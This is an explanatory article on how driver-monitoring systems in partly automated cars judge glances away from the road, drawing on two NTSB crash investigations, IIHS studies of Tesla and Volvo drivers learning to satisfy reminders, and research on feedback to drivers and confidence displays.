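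What drivers notice also depends on what they expect. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes and reported hazards. When half the clips contained a hazard, younger participants needed about a quarter of a second to be right 80 percent of the time, and older ones a little under half a second. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, people missed 57 percent of the hazards in brief viewings. Stopped cars on a motorway are even rarer. A half-second look can be enough for a driver who expects trouble but nearly useless for one who doesn't, and a camera would record both looks identically.

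### Three rules for judging glances

The simplest rule is a timer for one continuous glance away. After five seconds, the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car escalates its response and eventually brakes. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The rule is easy to explain and rarely interrupts a driver who is only checking a mirror. However, it does not count earlier glances away, so a driver who looked up for 0.2 seconds just before each deadline could spend 96 percent of the time looking elsewhere without triggering an alert.

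Euro NCAP adds a second limit for repeated glances. According to the NTSB's description of the October 2025 version, a system must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The total resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The July 2026 version is looser. It allows a single glance of between three and four seconds and lets carmakers propose alternatives to the ten-second total. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) also lets the carmaker choose how long the driver must look at the road to reset the total, but the carmaker must declare this time before the test. A carmaker could therefore formally meet the ten-second limit but weaken it by choosing a short reset time, although an examiner would know the choice.

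Katja Kircher, Christer Ahlstrom and colleagues at a Swedish road research institute designed the third rule, AttenD, which represents attention as a buffer that holds at most two seconds. The buffer drains in real time while the driver looks away from the road. It starts to refill 0.1 seconds after the driver looks back, which allows for the eyes to refocus and the mind to return to the road. When the driver glances at the mirrors or speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after one second. When the buffer reaches zero, the software classes the driver as distracted. It then issues a warning if the car is going faster than 50 km/h and the driver is not signaling, braking or steering sharply.

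The rule responds both to one long glance away and to a series of short ones. If the buffer refills as fast as it drains, a driver who repeatedly looks away for longer than they look back will eventually empty it, however short each glance is. A driver can therefore look away for a little under half the time without ever emptying the buffer. The October 2025 limits allow roughly 80 percent, because a driver could accumulate nearly ten seconds of glances away before each two-second look at the road.

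A stricter rule also produces more warnings, and some will be wrong. In the Swedish road test, seven people drove about 4,350 km each in an instrumented Saab and triggered an average of 564 AttenD warnings, roughly one every 8 km. Some drivers triggered far more than others. It is unknown how many of these warnings were justified, because there was no agreed standard of distraction to check them against. Percent road center fell at about the same moments as the buffer emptied, but this is weak evidence that the warnings were justified, since both measures use the same eye-tracking data and errors in it would tend to affect both.

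All three rules also apply much the same limits on an empty road and at a busy junction. *DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) draws on a theory that defines attention by what the situation demands. Drivers are attentive if they gather enough information for the driving task, even if they are also doing something else. By this definition, two seconds of looking away may be harmless on a clear, straight road but far too long at roadworks. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* extends AttenD in this direction with several buffers, so that a driver may have to look in more than one place. But the car must then determine what each situation demands, and its sensors may have missed what the driver needs to see.

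### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode was traveling at about 120 km/h on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, toward a Honda stopped in the same lane. The road was lit and dry, and a driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 meters, or 12 seconds, away. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or swerving, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

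The car's other safeguards offered little protection. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to respond reliably in such conditions. Avoiding the Honda therefore depended on the driver, and the camera was meant to check that the driver was watching.

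The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. Over the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded the driver looking at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and then the road for 0.2. In total, the driver looked at the road for one second. The table applies the three rules to this record, assuming that the AttenD buffer was full at the start and refills as fast as it drains.

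| Gaze | Time left before impact when it ended | Ford's timer | Total time away | AttenD buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, 1.4 s | 3.6 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road, 0.4 s | 3.2 s | 0 | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Screen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | 0 |
| Road, 0.4 s | 1.2 s | 0 | 3.0 s | 0.3 s |
| Screen, 1.0 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 0 |
| Road, 0.2 s | 0 | 0 | 4.0 s | 0.1 s |

Ford's timer never gets beyond 1.6 of its five seconds, so it gives no alert. None of the glances reaches Euro NCAP's three-second limit, and their total within these five seconds is well below ten seconds. Only AttenD reacts, when its buffer runs out 0.9 seconds into the second look at the screen, about 2.3 seconds and 77 meters before impact.

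That result does not depend much on the assumed refill rate. The buffer would empty 2.6 seconds before impact with no refilling, and 2.0 seconds before impact with refilling at twice the assumed rate. The starting level matters more. If the buffer had started half full, it would have run out four seconds before impact, with about 134 meters to go. The camera recorded five samples a second, so the length of each glance is uncertain by about 0.2 seconds.

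The 2.3 seconds would probably not have been enough. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as drivers looked back at the road. After glances away from the road of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and avoided every collision. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. The San Antonio driver would have had slightly less time than these participants, and would first have had to react to the warning and look up.

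In the 30 seconds before the crash, the driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each with a visual warning and a chime. Each followed a continuous glance away from the road of at least five seconds, and possibly eight, because the chime comes later if the driver is looking at the instrument panel. The NTSB added these glances to the four seconds in the table and estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That exceeds Euro NCAP's ten-second total, so a system built to the October 2025 limits would have given another warning unless the driver had reset the count by looking at the road for two seconds.

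The margin is smaller than this estimate suggests. The glance that led to the first alert began at least 34 seconds before impact, so most of it fell outside the last 30 seconds. Without that part, the total is 10 to 13 seconds, plus any time the driver kept looking away after each alert. About 13 to 16 seconds passed between the first alert and the start of the next long glance, which is ample time for a two-second look. If such a look cleared the count, the total would have reached only 9 to 12 seconds by impact. The warning might then have come a few seconds before the crash or not at all.

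Euro NCAP's limit on single glances makes a clearer difference, because it would have produced the second alert 10 to 13 seconds before impact instead of 8. But even the actual alert came when the Honda was in plain view, about 270 meters ahead. Only a look at the road ends the alert, so the driver must have looked up, but then went back to the screen. An earlier or stricter alert would have given the driver another chance, but the record gives little reason to think the driver would have used it.

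After the second alert, the software again rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford's rule treated a glance at the road as the end of the distraction, when the glance had only interrupted it. The NTSB concluded that such a system needs to evaluate the pattern of glances over a longer period. A simpler measure, one of the published rules that NHTSA lists, would also have revealed the problem. It adds up the time spent looking away within a six-second window, and this driver had looked away for at least four of the last six seconds.

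### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was traveling at about 116 km/h through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 72 km/h (45 mph). It hit a car that had stopped in the left lane behind a broken-down one. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and the NTSB estimated a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

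The monitoring system gave one alert, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, it recorded the driver's gaze as on the road and rated the driver as attentive with high confidence. The NTSB found that the driver was probably using a phone. When investigators re-created the situation in a similar car, the camera could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at an object in front of it.

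Changing the rule would not have helped here, because a record of five unbroken seconds of looking at the road keeps Ford's timer at zero, adds nothing to the total time away and lets the AttenD buffer fill up. In Philadelphia the record itself was wrong. The San Antonio record of the driver's glances was fairly accurate, but the rule produced the wrong conclusion from it. A designer therefore has to test the gaze measurements separately from the rule that uses them. The confidence score cannot replace this test, since it was higher in Philadelphia, where the measurements were wrong.

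The system was not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness, and the feature that detected drowsiness from the driver's steering could not work while the car was steering. Euro NCAP now awards points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs, but its protocol lets carmakers choose the method. A drunk driver may watch the road and still react late, so tracking gaze alone is unlikely to be enough to detect impairment.

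### Estimating hidden states

Workload, trust and readiness to take over are even harder to measure than attention because they have no single outward sign. Researchers try to estimate them by combining several weaker clues. Some clues come from driving itself, such as the steering and braking that one 2024 method uses to estimate workload on real roads. That method has much less data once the car does both.

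Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, estimated three states in a simulated Level 3 car: trust, workload and perceived risk. Each runs from 0 to 1. Earlier methods usually treat errors as random with a known distribution, which takes a lot of data to establish for each person. Jeevanandam and Jain assume only that errors stay within certain bounds, so their method gives a set of possible values instead of a single best guess. A model fitted to each driver carries the estimate forward every second:

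next state = A × current state + B × difficulty of the road + C + unexplained change

Suppose a driver reports a trust of 0.60. Drivers answer in steps of 0.05, so with rounding alone, the true value could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.625. If people's reports can also be off by 0.10, the range widens to 0.475 to 0.725. The range then shifts and usually grows every second, to allow for unexplained changes. The driver's behavior can narrow it again. If this driver never uses the automation when trust is below 0.5, and the automation is on, the software can rule out everything below 0.5.

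Twenty people aged 19 to 33 each made one continuous drive that included several construction zones. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked, and they rated their trust, workload and perceived risk when the car stopped at certain intersections. For most participants, the estimates reached at least 75 percent consistency in testing. The method also predicted whether people would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later better than a particle filter, a common probabilistic method, did.

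The 75 percent consistency figure means little without the width of the ranges, and it is not the same as 75 percent accuracy. A range that covers the whole scale is consistent with any answer but gives the car no information. The automation in the experiment also never failed, so the results do not show whether the estimates would reveal that a driver was unready to take over. The method also depends on people's reports about themselves. About two weeks after the crash, the San Antonio driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road."

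Halin and colleagues propose combining drowsiness, workload, distraction, emotions and intoxication into a single index of how much of the driver's capacity is available. One option they suggest is a weighted average, but this could hide a serious problem. With five equally weighted components, a driver who is asleep but normal on the other four would show a deficit of only 20 percent. Using the worst component instead would avoid this, though one faulty measurement could then trigger an alarm. They acknowledge that reliable ways of estimating the index have yet to be developed.

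Attention is harder to measure when the car talks to its driver. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation, or may only have done what the car asked. Looking, understanding, intending to act and being able to act are separate, and they develop at different speeds. A look that follows a prompt is therefore weaker evidence of attention than an equally long look the driver makes unasked. Feng recommends checking drivers' understanding separately from how well they then control the car, and counting how often a system wrongly classifies a driver as ready as well as measuring its average accuracy.

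## Telling drivers how they are doing

Designers of software that monitors a driver's attention must decide what feedback to give the driver and when. The software can give a reminder within seconds of a lapse, while the driver can still correct it. It can display a running assessment during the drive so that the driver can adjust. It can also provide a report after the car has parked, when reading it won't distract the driver from the road. Cars on sale rely mainly on reminders, and researchers have filmed how drivers respond to them on real roads.

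### How reminders escalate

An attention reminder usually starts mildly and grows stronger until the driver responds. A mild start is less annoying and less likely to startle a driver into swerving or braking hard (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). Later steps add sound or vibration, because people respond more often when an alert reaches several senses at once.

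IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) recommends a five-step sequence. The table compares it with the one Mueller and colleagues recorded in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, a Level 2 system.

| Step | IIHS recommendation | 2020 Tesla Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief visual reminder | Small grey icon, written instruction and flashing blue light, with no sound |
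| 2 | More urgent visual reminder, plus sound or vibration | Icon turns red, light flashes faster, one short tone |
| 3 | Visual, audible and physical alerts together | As in step 2, with two short tones |
| 4 | All three alerts, plus pulses of the brakes | Large red icon, continuous tone, car slows down, lockout |
| 5 | Hazard lights, gradual stop, lockout | |

A lockout prevents the driver from using the system again for the rest of the drive. IIHS would also lock out drivers who reach a maximum number of reminders, even if they answer every one.

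The two sequences differ most in their timing. IIHS wants sound or vibration to follow quickly if the driver does not react. When drivers ignored the Tesla's first step, it lasted 13 seconds on average and up to about 15. At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 meters in 15 seconds, and a driver looking at a phone gets no signal during that time.

IIHS also objects to systems that switch themselves off when the driver ignores repeated alerts, because if the driver has fallen ill, nobody is then steering. However, international rules require steering assistance to give escalating warnings to hold the wheel and eventually disengage, according to a University of Leeds report for the UK's Department for Transport.

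*Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021), the paper behind the IIHS recommendations, warns carmakers that adopting only some of them could make disengagement more dangerous. For example, a carmaker might install a good camera, use it to justify hands-free driving, and leave the reminders as slow as before.

### What new Tesla drivers learned

Mueller and colleagues, who work at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied 14 people who each drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each received about an hour and a half of training. Cameras recorded their faces and hands and the car's screen. Autopilot checked attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. The car had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it to check attention.

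The volunteers drove 12,161 miles (about 19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, roughly one every 5 km. They ended 98 percent of the reminders during the first step, after about three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those led to a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

| Week | Reminders that ended at step 1, per 1,000 miles | Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
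|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of mild reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalated ones fell by 64 percent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the sequence. They did other things until the icon appeared, nudged the wheel and carried on. By week four, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than in week one. In the periods around mild reminders, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

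Drivers triggered fewer of the reminders that inconvenienced them. A mild reminder requires only a nudge of the wheel, while a lockout disables Autopilot for the rest of the drive. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users of such systems found reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant. The sequence therefore changed behavior, but drivers learned to avoid escalation rather than to watch the road.

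The effect on where drivers looked is less clear. Around mild reminders, they spent 9 percentage points more of their time in week four looking down or over their shoulder, but 8 points less looking at the car's screen, so the share of time they spent looking at the road probably changed very little. Mueller and colleagues analyzed only the seconds around each reminder, so their results do not show whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips.

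The torque sensor made errors in both directions. Where the video showed the driver's hands, 52 percent of the mild reminders began while at least one hand was on the wheel. These drivers were doing what Tesla required, but a resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register it. In 126 other cases, drivers ended a reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Drivers could also turn a dial on the wheel, which the system counted as attention.

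The reminder itself could distract drivers. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a mild reminder, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. The share fell because they looked at the screen where the reminder appeared. A driver who was already watching the road with a hand on the wheel therefore had to look away to respond to a mistaken reminder.

Mueller and colleagues interpret the lockouts as prolonged disengagement, and some of their data supports this. Escalation was more likely when drivers spent more time on activities unrelated to driving, and less likely when they had both hands on the wheel. However, in eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands, a hand was on the wheel when the first alert began. More than half of all lockouts happened in the first week. Some new users may not have understood that they had to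 apply a turning force to the wheel, not just grip it. Three of the four drivers who had been locked out later tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases within two seconds, so the lockout message was probably unclear as well.

### Eating with one hand on the wheel

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) ran a parallel study with 29 drivers and two 2017 Volvo S90s. Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, also used a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel. The researchers measured how often drivers used their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. They divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study.

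| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before both updates) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (after the steering update) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (after both updates) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

The percentages are shares of driving time spent on these activities. Groups A and B became much more distracted while using Pilot Assist as the month went on, while group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups, but groups A and B were less distracted with the system on than off in the first half of the month and more distracted only in the second.

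The figures for those two groups also come from very little driving. Group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour in the second half of the month, and group B for 36 minutes, so a few long meals could account for much of the rise. Group C used it for almost 26 hours over the month, which makes its figures more dependable.

Only group C drove with Volvo's redesigned reminder, which showed two hands on a wheel, changed from amber to red and added increasingly insistent tones. Group C was also the most distracted group, but the new reminder was not necessarily the cause, because the researchers had recruited its members for driving a lot on motorways and had emphasized the system's benefits when training them.

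Drivers in all three groups kept at least one hand on the wheel for nearly all of their time with Pilot Assist. The lowest figure was about 94 percent, for group A in the second half of the month. But a driver can meet a hands-on requirement while eating with the other hand. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that if drivers learn that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds," they will do that.

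### Changes since these cars were built

Tesla has since released an update that lets the cabin camera detect inattention while Autopilot is on (Not Tesla App, *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*). In December 2023, US regulators pressed Tesla into recalling nearly all the cars it had sold in the country because its driver monitoring was too lax, AgriNews (2023) reported. The remedy was a software update that, according to Newsio, made visual alerts more prominent, added checks, and eventually suspended drivers from the steering feature if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

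The problem affected more than one carmaker. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports ratings for 14 systems from nine brands: one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In Automotive Fleet, Alexandra Mueller said many systems lacked reminders early and forceful enough to rouse a driver whose mind was wandering.

Tesla later relaxed its monitoring in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that still requires the driver to watch the road. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reports that a 2025 update made the camera less sensitive to brief glances away, a change that a Tesla vice president called "much needed." TeslaMagz reports that early reviewers of a 2026 version could look away for close to a minute in easy conditions, but that the system was stricter in heavy traffic.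 If that is accurate, the limit is many times longer than the five seconds that Ford's system allowed in the San Antonio crash.

These changes make it harder to use warnings as a measure of safety, because a driver looking at the same things gets fewer warnings under a more lenient rule. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that drivers had received a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5 percent of 513 million automated lane changes. It takes this as a sign of high attentiveness, but the low rate could also reflect a lenient warning rule.

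### Asking drivers about the road

A reminder that requires only a nudge or a glance gives the driver no reason to take in the traffic. Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng tested questions instead in two simulator experiments, published in 2025 and described in NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*. Drivers heard a beep and received a text message with a question about their surroundings, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. To answer that question properly, they had to look in the mirror and judge the gap.

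In the first experiment, 24 people each made six drives in a partly automated car and could do other things if they wished. On some drives they got questions about driving, on some they got everyday questions such as whether they had eaten breakfast, and on the rest they got none. They had to take control at some point in every drive, and did this best when they had been answering questions about driving. The everyday questions also helped somewhat, which Feng attributes to relieving boredom. Part of the benefit of the driving questions therefore probably came from having something to do rather than from thinking about the road.

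In the second experiment, 24 other people did the same drives but earned money for solving anagrams on their phones. They drove worse under all conditions, and the questions made almost no difference. This is a serious limitation, because the drivers who most need help are those absorbed in something else. A phone conversation or a work message may distract a driver at least as much as a small cash prize.

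Such questions also become more of a problem with use. Drivers have to look away from the road to read each one on a screen, and regular drivers may learn to answer "yes" without checking. A car could compare some answers with its own sensor data, but not answers about a hazard its sensors had missed.

### Feedback during the drive

Drivers might need fewer reminders if continuous feedback let them correct themselves. The feedback could be a measurement, a judgement of that measurement or an instruction based on it. *Information, assessment, or decision* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025) compared all three. Joost de Winter, who argued against shared steering in the debate with Abbink, was a co-author.

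Twenty-nine people manually drove an 11 km simulated route four times, once without feedback and once with each of three kinds. The feedback covered their speed and their distance from the car ahead, and it appeared in a small area on the dashboard as numbers, a thumbs up or down, or a short text such as "slow down." The analysis of their driving includes 27 of the 29 people.

| | No feedback | Numbers | Thumbs up or down | Instruction |
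|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time above the speed limit | 22.1% | 26.1% | 24.3% | 20.1% |
| Time less than two seconds behind the car ahead | 19.7% | 23.2% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| How acceptable drivers found the speed feedback (0–100) | – | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.1 |

Average speed and average following distance did not differ reliably between the four drives. Drivers spent the least time above the limit when they got instructions, and Picco and colleagues conclude that instructions work best, but the evidence is modest. Drivers did better with instructions than the average of all four drives, but that average includes the drive with numbers, which was the worst. Compared with no feedback, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The only reliable differences from driving without feedback came when drivers saw the numbers. They then spent more time above the limit and drove 1.3 km/h faster on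 a stretch of motorway. Picco and colleagues suggest that an extra speed display may have made them feel safer.

The thresholds may also have weakened the judgements and instructions. The thumb turned down only when a driver exceeded the limit by 5.4 km/h or came within 1.2 seconds of the car ahead, although the researchers counted anything above the limit or below two seconds as unsafe. In the drive with thumbs, people were above the limit 24.3 percent of the time but saw a thumbs down for their speed only 6.3 percent of the time, so the dashboard showed a thumbs up for about three-quarters of the time they were speeding. A designer might choose such a margin to avoid nagging, but a thumbs up signals that speeding slightly is acceptable. Showing no symbol within the margin would avoid this.

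Drivers liked the speed instructions least, and some said they disliked being told what to do or felt they could decide better than the car. For following distance, which drivers have no gauge to show them, the three kinds of feedback were about equally acceptable. Drivers may more easily accept instructions about things they cannot readily measure.

Picco and colleagues think the main problem is motivation. Their participants reported little difficulty in judging speed or distance, so the feedback gave them little new information. Two earlier studies they discuss support this. In an on-road experiment by Mullen and others, feedback alone had no effect on speeding, while a monetary reward reduced it with or without feedback. In a Dutch trial by Bolderdijk and others, drivers whose insurance charges depended on how they drove slowed down, even though most never logged in to see their feedback.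 But the effect of rewards may not last, since people tend to return to their old habits when the payments stop.

Partial automation changes this argument because the car controls speed and distance while the driver mainly watches. People can check their speed at a glance, but they have no gauge for their own attention. The driver in San Antonio told Ford he had definitely been paying attention. Drivers might therefore learn more from feedback about their attention than about their speed. That would be useful only if feedback can correct what people believe about themselves.

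### Whether feedback corrects self-knowledge

*Effect of performance feedback (or lack thereof) on driver calibration* (2012) tested on a track how feedback affects calibration, meaning how closely drivers' opinions of their own performance match the measurements. Twenty-four people completed a series of tasks in an instrumented van, and half of them received feedback. Drivers generally judged themselves more accurately as the session went on, but feedback had no consistent effect, and in some cases the people who received it did worse. Drivers may have learned much of what the feedback could have taught them through practice alone.

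*Tell Them How They Did* (Forster et al., 2019) examines how well people operate driving automation. A driver who means to switch on Level 3 may press the wrong button, activate Level 2 and think Level 3 is on. This mistake is dangerous because the driver may stop watching the road in a car that needs supervision.

Fifty-five BMW employees in a simulator switched between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, completing each of six kinds of switch five times. After every switch, an experimenter told 27 of them how well they had performed on a five-point scale, while the other 28 received no feedback. All 55 then rated how easy the switch had been. Those who received feedback tended to give more cautious ratings for both switches into Level 3 and one of the two into Level 2. They rated the other switch into Level 2 as easier, and feedback made no difference to the ratings for switches back to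 manual driving.

Feedback did not make people faster at completing the switches. Forster and colleagues point out that it came after the event and usually did not explain what the driver had done wrong. A driver who is told they made an error, but not that they pressed the Level 2 button, can't easily tell what to correct. Drivers' more cautious ratings of themselves also don't prove better self-knowledge. That would require evidence that each driver's rating had moved closer to their actual performance.

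Operators also need to notice when the automation has become less reliable. *Feedback on system or operator performance* (Sarter and Lu, 2019) compared two groups of ten people who identified targets with the help of automation whose reliability changed. One group received feedback on the automation's performance and the other on their own. The first group adjusted their estimates of the automation's reliability more promptly, especially when the changes were large and long-lasting. Their trust ratings and task performance were no better than the other group's.

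Information about a machine is, unsurprisingly, a better guide to it than information about its operator. The result still matters because a car has limited display space, and a driver who sees only a score for their own attention gets no direct sign that the lane detection has started to fail. However, better knowledge of the automation's reliability did not improve results in this experiment, so a designer should not assume that drivers will act on it. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

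### Reports after the drive

Feedback after a drive comes too late to prevent the lapses it describes, but drivers can read it without looking away from traffic. It can also show patterns that a single reminder would miss. Donmez, Boyle and Lee examined feedback both during and after driving in a 2008 paper on reducing distraction. According to *Effect of performance feedback*, earlier research had shown that feedback improved behavior and performance, but had not explicitly examined whether drivers became better at judging themselves.

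The form of the report affects whether people understand it. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) showed more than 500 people aged 18 to 25 different versions of a report on simulated driving (CHOP, *Giving Feedback That Resonates with Young Drivers*). A summary made readers feel more motivated to improve, and a list of four things to work on was easier to understand than a list of eight. The short list was hard to use alone but easiest to use with the summary. Readers understood the list best when it put their worst results first, and they found numbers easier to use than letter grades. Comparing readers with their peers did not significantly affect their motivation.

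The researchers in this study measured opinions rather than behavior, and the reports were not about the readers' own driving. Picco and colleagues found that the speed feedback people liked best was associated with the most speeding, so a popular format is not necessarily effective. The results are still useful for choosing a layout.

A report to the driver of a partly automated car might read: "You drove for 40 minutes with lane centering on. You looked away from the road 11 times for more than three seconds each, and 9 of those glances were at the central screen. Next time, set the navigation before you leave." This report gives a total, identifies the main cause and suggests one change. Forster's participants usually lacked this kind of detail.

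Any errors in the measurements would carry over into the report. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was probably using a phone, but the camera recorded the driver as looking at the road. A report based on that recording would have given the driver a good rating for the last five seconds of the drive. Such a rating could do more harm than no report, because it would confirm the driver's mistaken belief that the habit was safe. A report should therefore leave out periods when the camera did not have a clear view, and carmakers should be careful about giving perfect scores.

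Commercial fleets can have supervisors discuss feedback with drivers. In a 2017 study of commercial drivers, Bell and others compared warning lights in the cab with coaching by supervisors, who used videos of the drivers' own behavior. A supervisor can ask why something happened and discuss what to do differently. A supervisor also has authority over the driver's job, so coaching combines information with an incentive, and a trial has to separate the two before anyone can attribute an improvement to the information. For private drivers, the nearest equivalents are a parent going through a teenager's report or an insurer offering a discount.

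### Design choices

The Tesla and Volvo studies suggest that a reminder should end only when the driver does what it is meant to prompt. Nudging the wheel should not end a reminder to watch the road, and neither should a glance of a fifth of a second, which was all Ford's system required. A continuous look of about two seconds, the reset used in Euro NCAP's October 2025 rules, is harder to perform absent-mindedly. The visual part of the reminder should also be as close as possible to the driver's view of the road, so that the driver does not have to look down at a central screen to respond.

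Reminders should include sound sooner than they did in the 2020 Tesla, but only if false reminders are rare. With a reminder every 5 km, half of them for drivers already holding the wheel, an early chime would punish people for complying. The same condition applies to IIHS's proposal to lock drivers out after a maximum number of reminders. That proposal addresses the habit the Tesla drivers learned, because even mild reminders would count toward the limit. But those drivers received about three reminders per trip, so with a limit of three, many of them would have lost the system on an ordinary trip, often because of sensor errors. Carmakers need to improve the sensor before they make the penalty stricter.

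Mueller and colleagues propose testing a sequence that adapts to the driver's record, escalating faster for someone who has already had several reminders on the same trip. Most drivers would still get a gentle first step, but others could no longer exploit the sequence. The change would also make the car less predictable, so the display should show why the sound came early, for example "third reminder in ten minutes."

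The evidence for a permanent attention score on the dashboard is weaker. Neither numbers nor thumb symbols reliably improved driving in Picco's experiment, and a score gives the driver one more thing to look at. It is better to show an instruction only when the driver needs to do something. The details can wait for the report. A carmaker that wants drivers to act on the report could offer a reward, such as cheaper insurance for those who keep their eyes on the road.

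## Showing the automation's limits while it is driving

A car that has stopped detecting the lane markings may continue straight for several seconds, so even a driver who is watching the road can miss the change. Carmakers report it with a status display, usually a dashboard icon. Several steps have to work for the icon to inform the driver. A camera records the road, and software looks for lane lines and calculates a confidence score, often from 0 to 1. A rule then converts the score into a simpler signal, such as a green icon above 0.5 and a grey one below. Finally, the driver has to notice the icon and understand it.

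An icon that shows the software's confidence can fail to warn the driver in three ways. The software may mistake a line of tar for a lane line with high confidence, so the icon stays green while the car follows the tar. The confidence may also fall without changing the icon, because the designer chose a low cutoff or added a delay to stop the icon from flickering. Or the icon may change without the driver noticing, as can easily happen with the small grey steering wheels that Carsten and Martens criticized in the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class. A more noticeable display solves only this last problem. Revealing a hidden drop in confidence requires a different rule for when the icon changes, and handling a confident error requires better sensing or a driver who is already watching the road.

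### Icons, confidence bars and margins

A designer can show the software's confidence as a bar instead of an icon that is on or off. *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Shull and colleagues, 2019) compared the two displays. Sixty people aged 25 to 40 spent about 40 minutes on a simulated interstate in a car that steered and controlled its speed, while they answered trivia questions on a tablet for what they believed was a bonus.

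One group saw only a green road icon. When the car had drifted almost out of its lane, a red steering wheel replaced the icon and a sound signaled the driver to take over. The other two groups also had a confidence bar, which shrank and turned yellow five seconds before this takeover request. One of these groups also heard a chime when the bar changed.

After the takeover request, both groups with a bar looked up sooner than the group with only an icon. Drivers with the bar and the chime also took control faster than either of the other groups, but the bar without the chime did not clearly shorten takeover time. The bar and chime gave drivers five seconds' notice that the icon group never got, and the bar had only three levels. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of an early warning with sound than about the value of showing confidence continuously.

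In two of the eight failures, the car drifted onto the shoulder while every display stayed normal. Only one of the 60 drivers took control in time both times. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane. Yet when asked how likely they would have been to take over without an alert, drivers answered near the middle of the scale on average. Drivers supervising a Level 2 car should do better, because the trivia bonus gave these participants a reason to look away, but a confidence bar still cannot warn drivers when the automation's confidence is wrong.

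People with only the icon reported more trust and comfort than those with a bar. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that the bar may have made people's trust better calibrated, since the automation was imperfect. False alarms may also explain the difference, because only the groups with a bar had them. Four times, the bar dropped and recovered without any failure.

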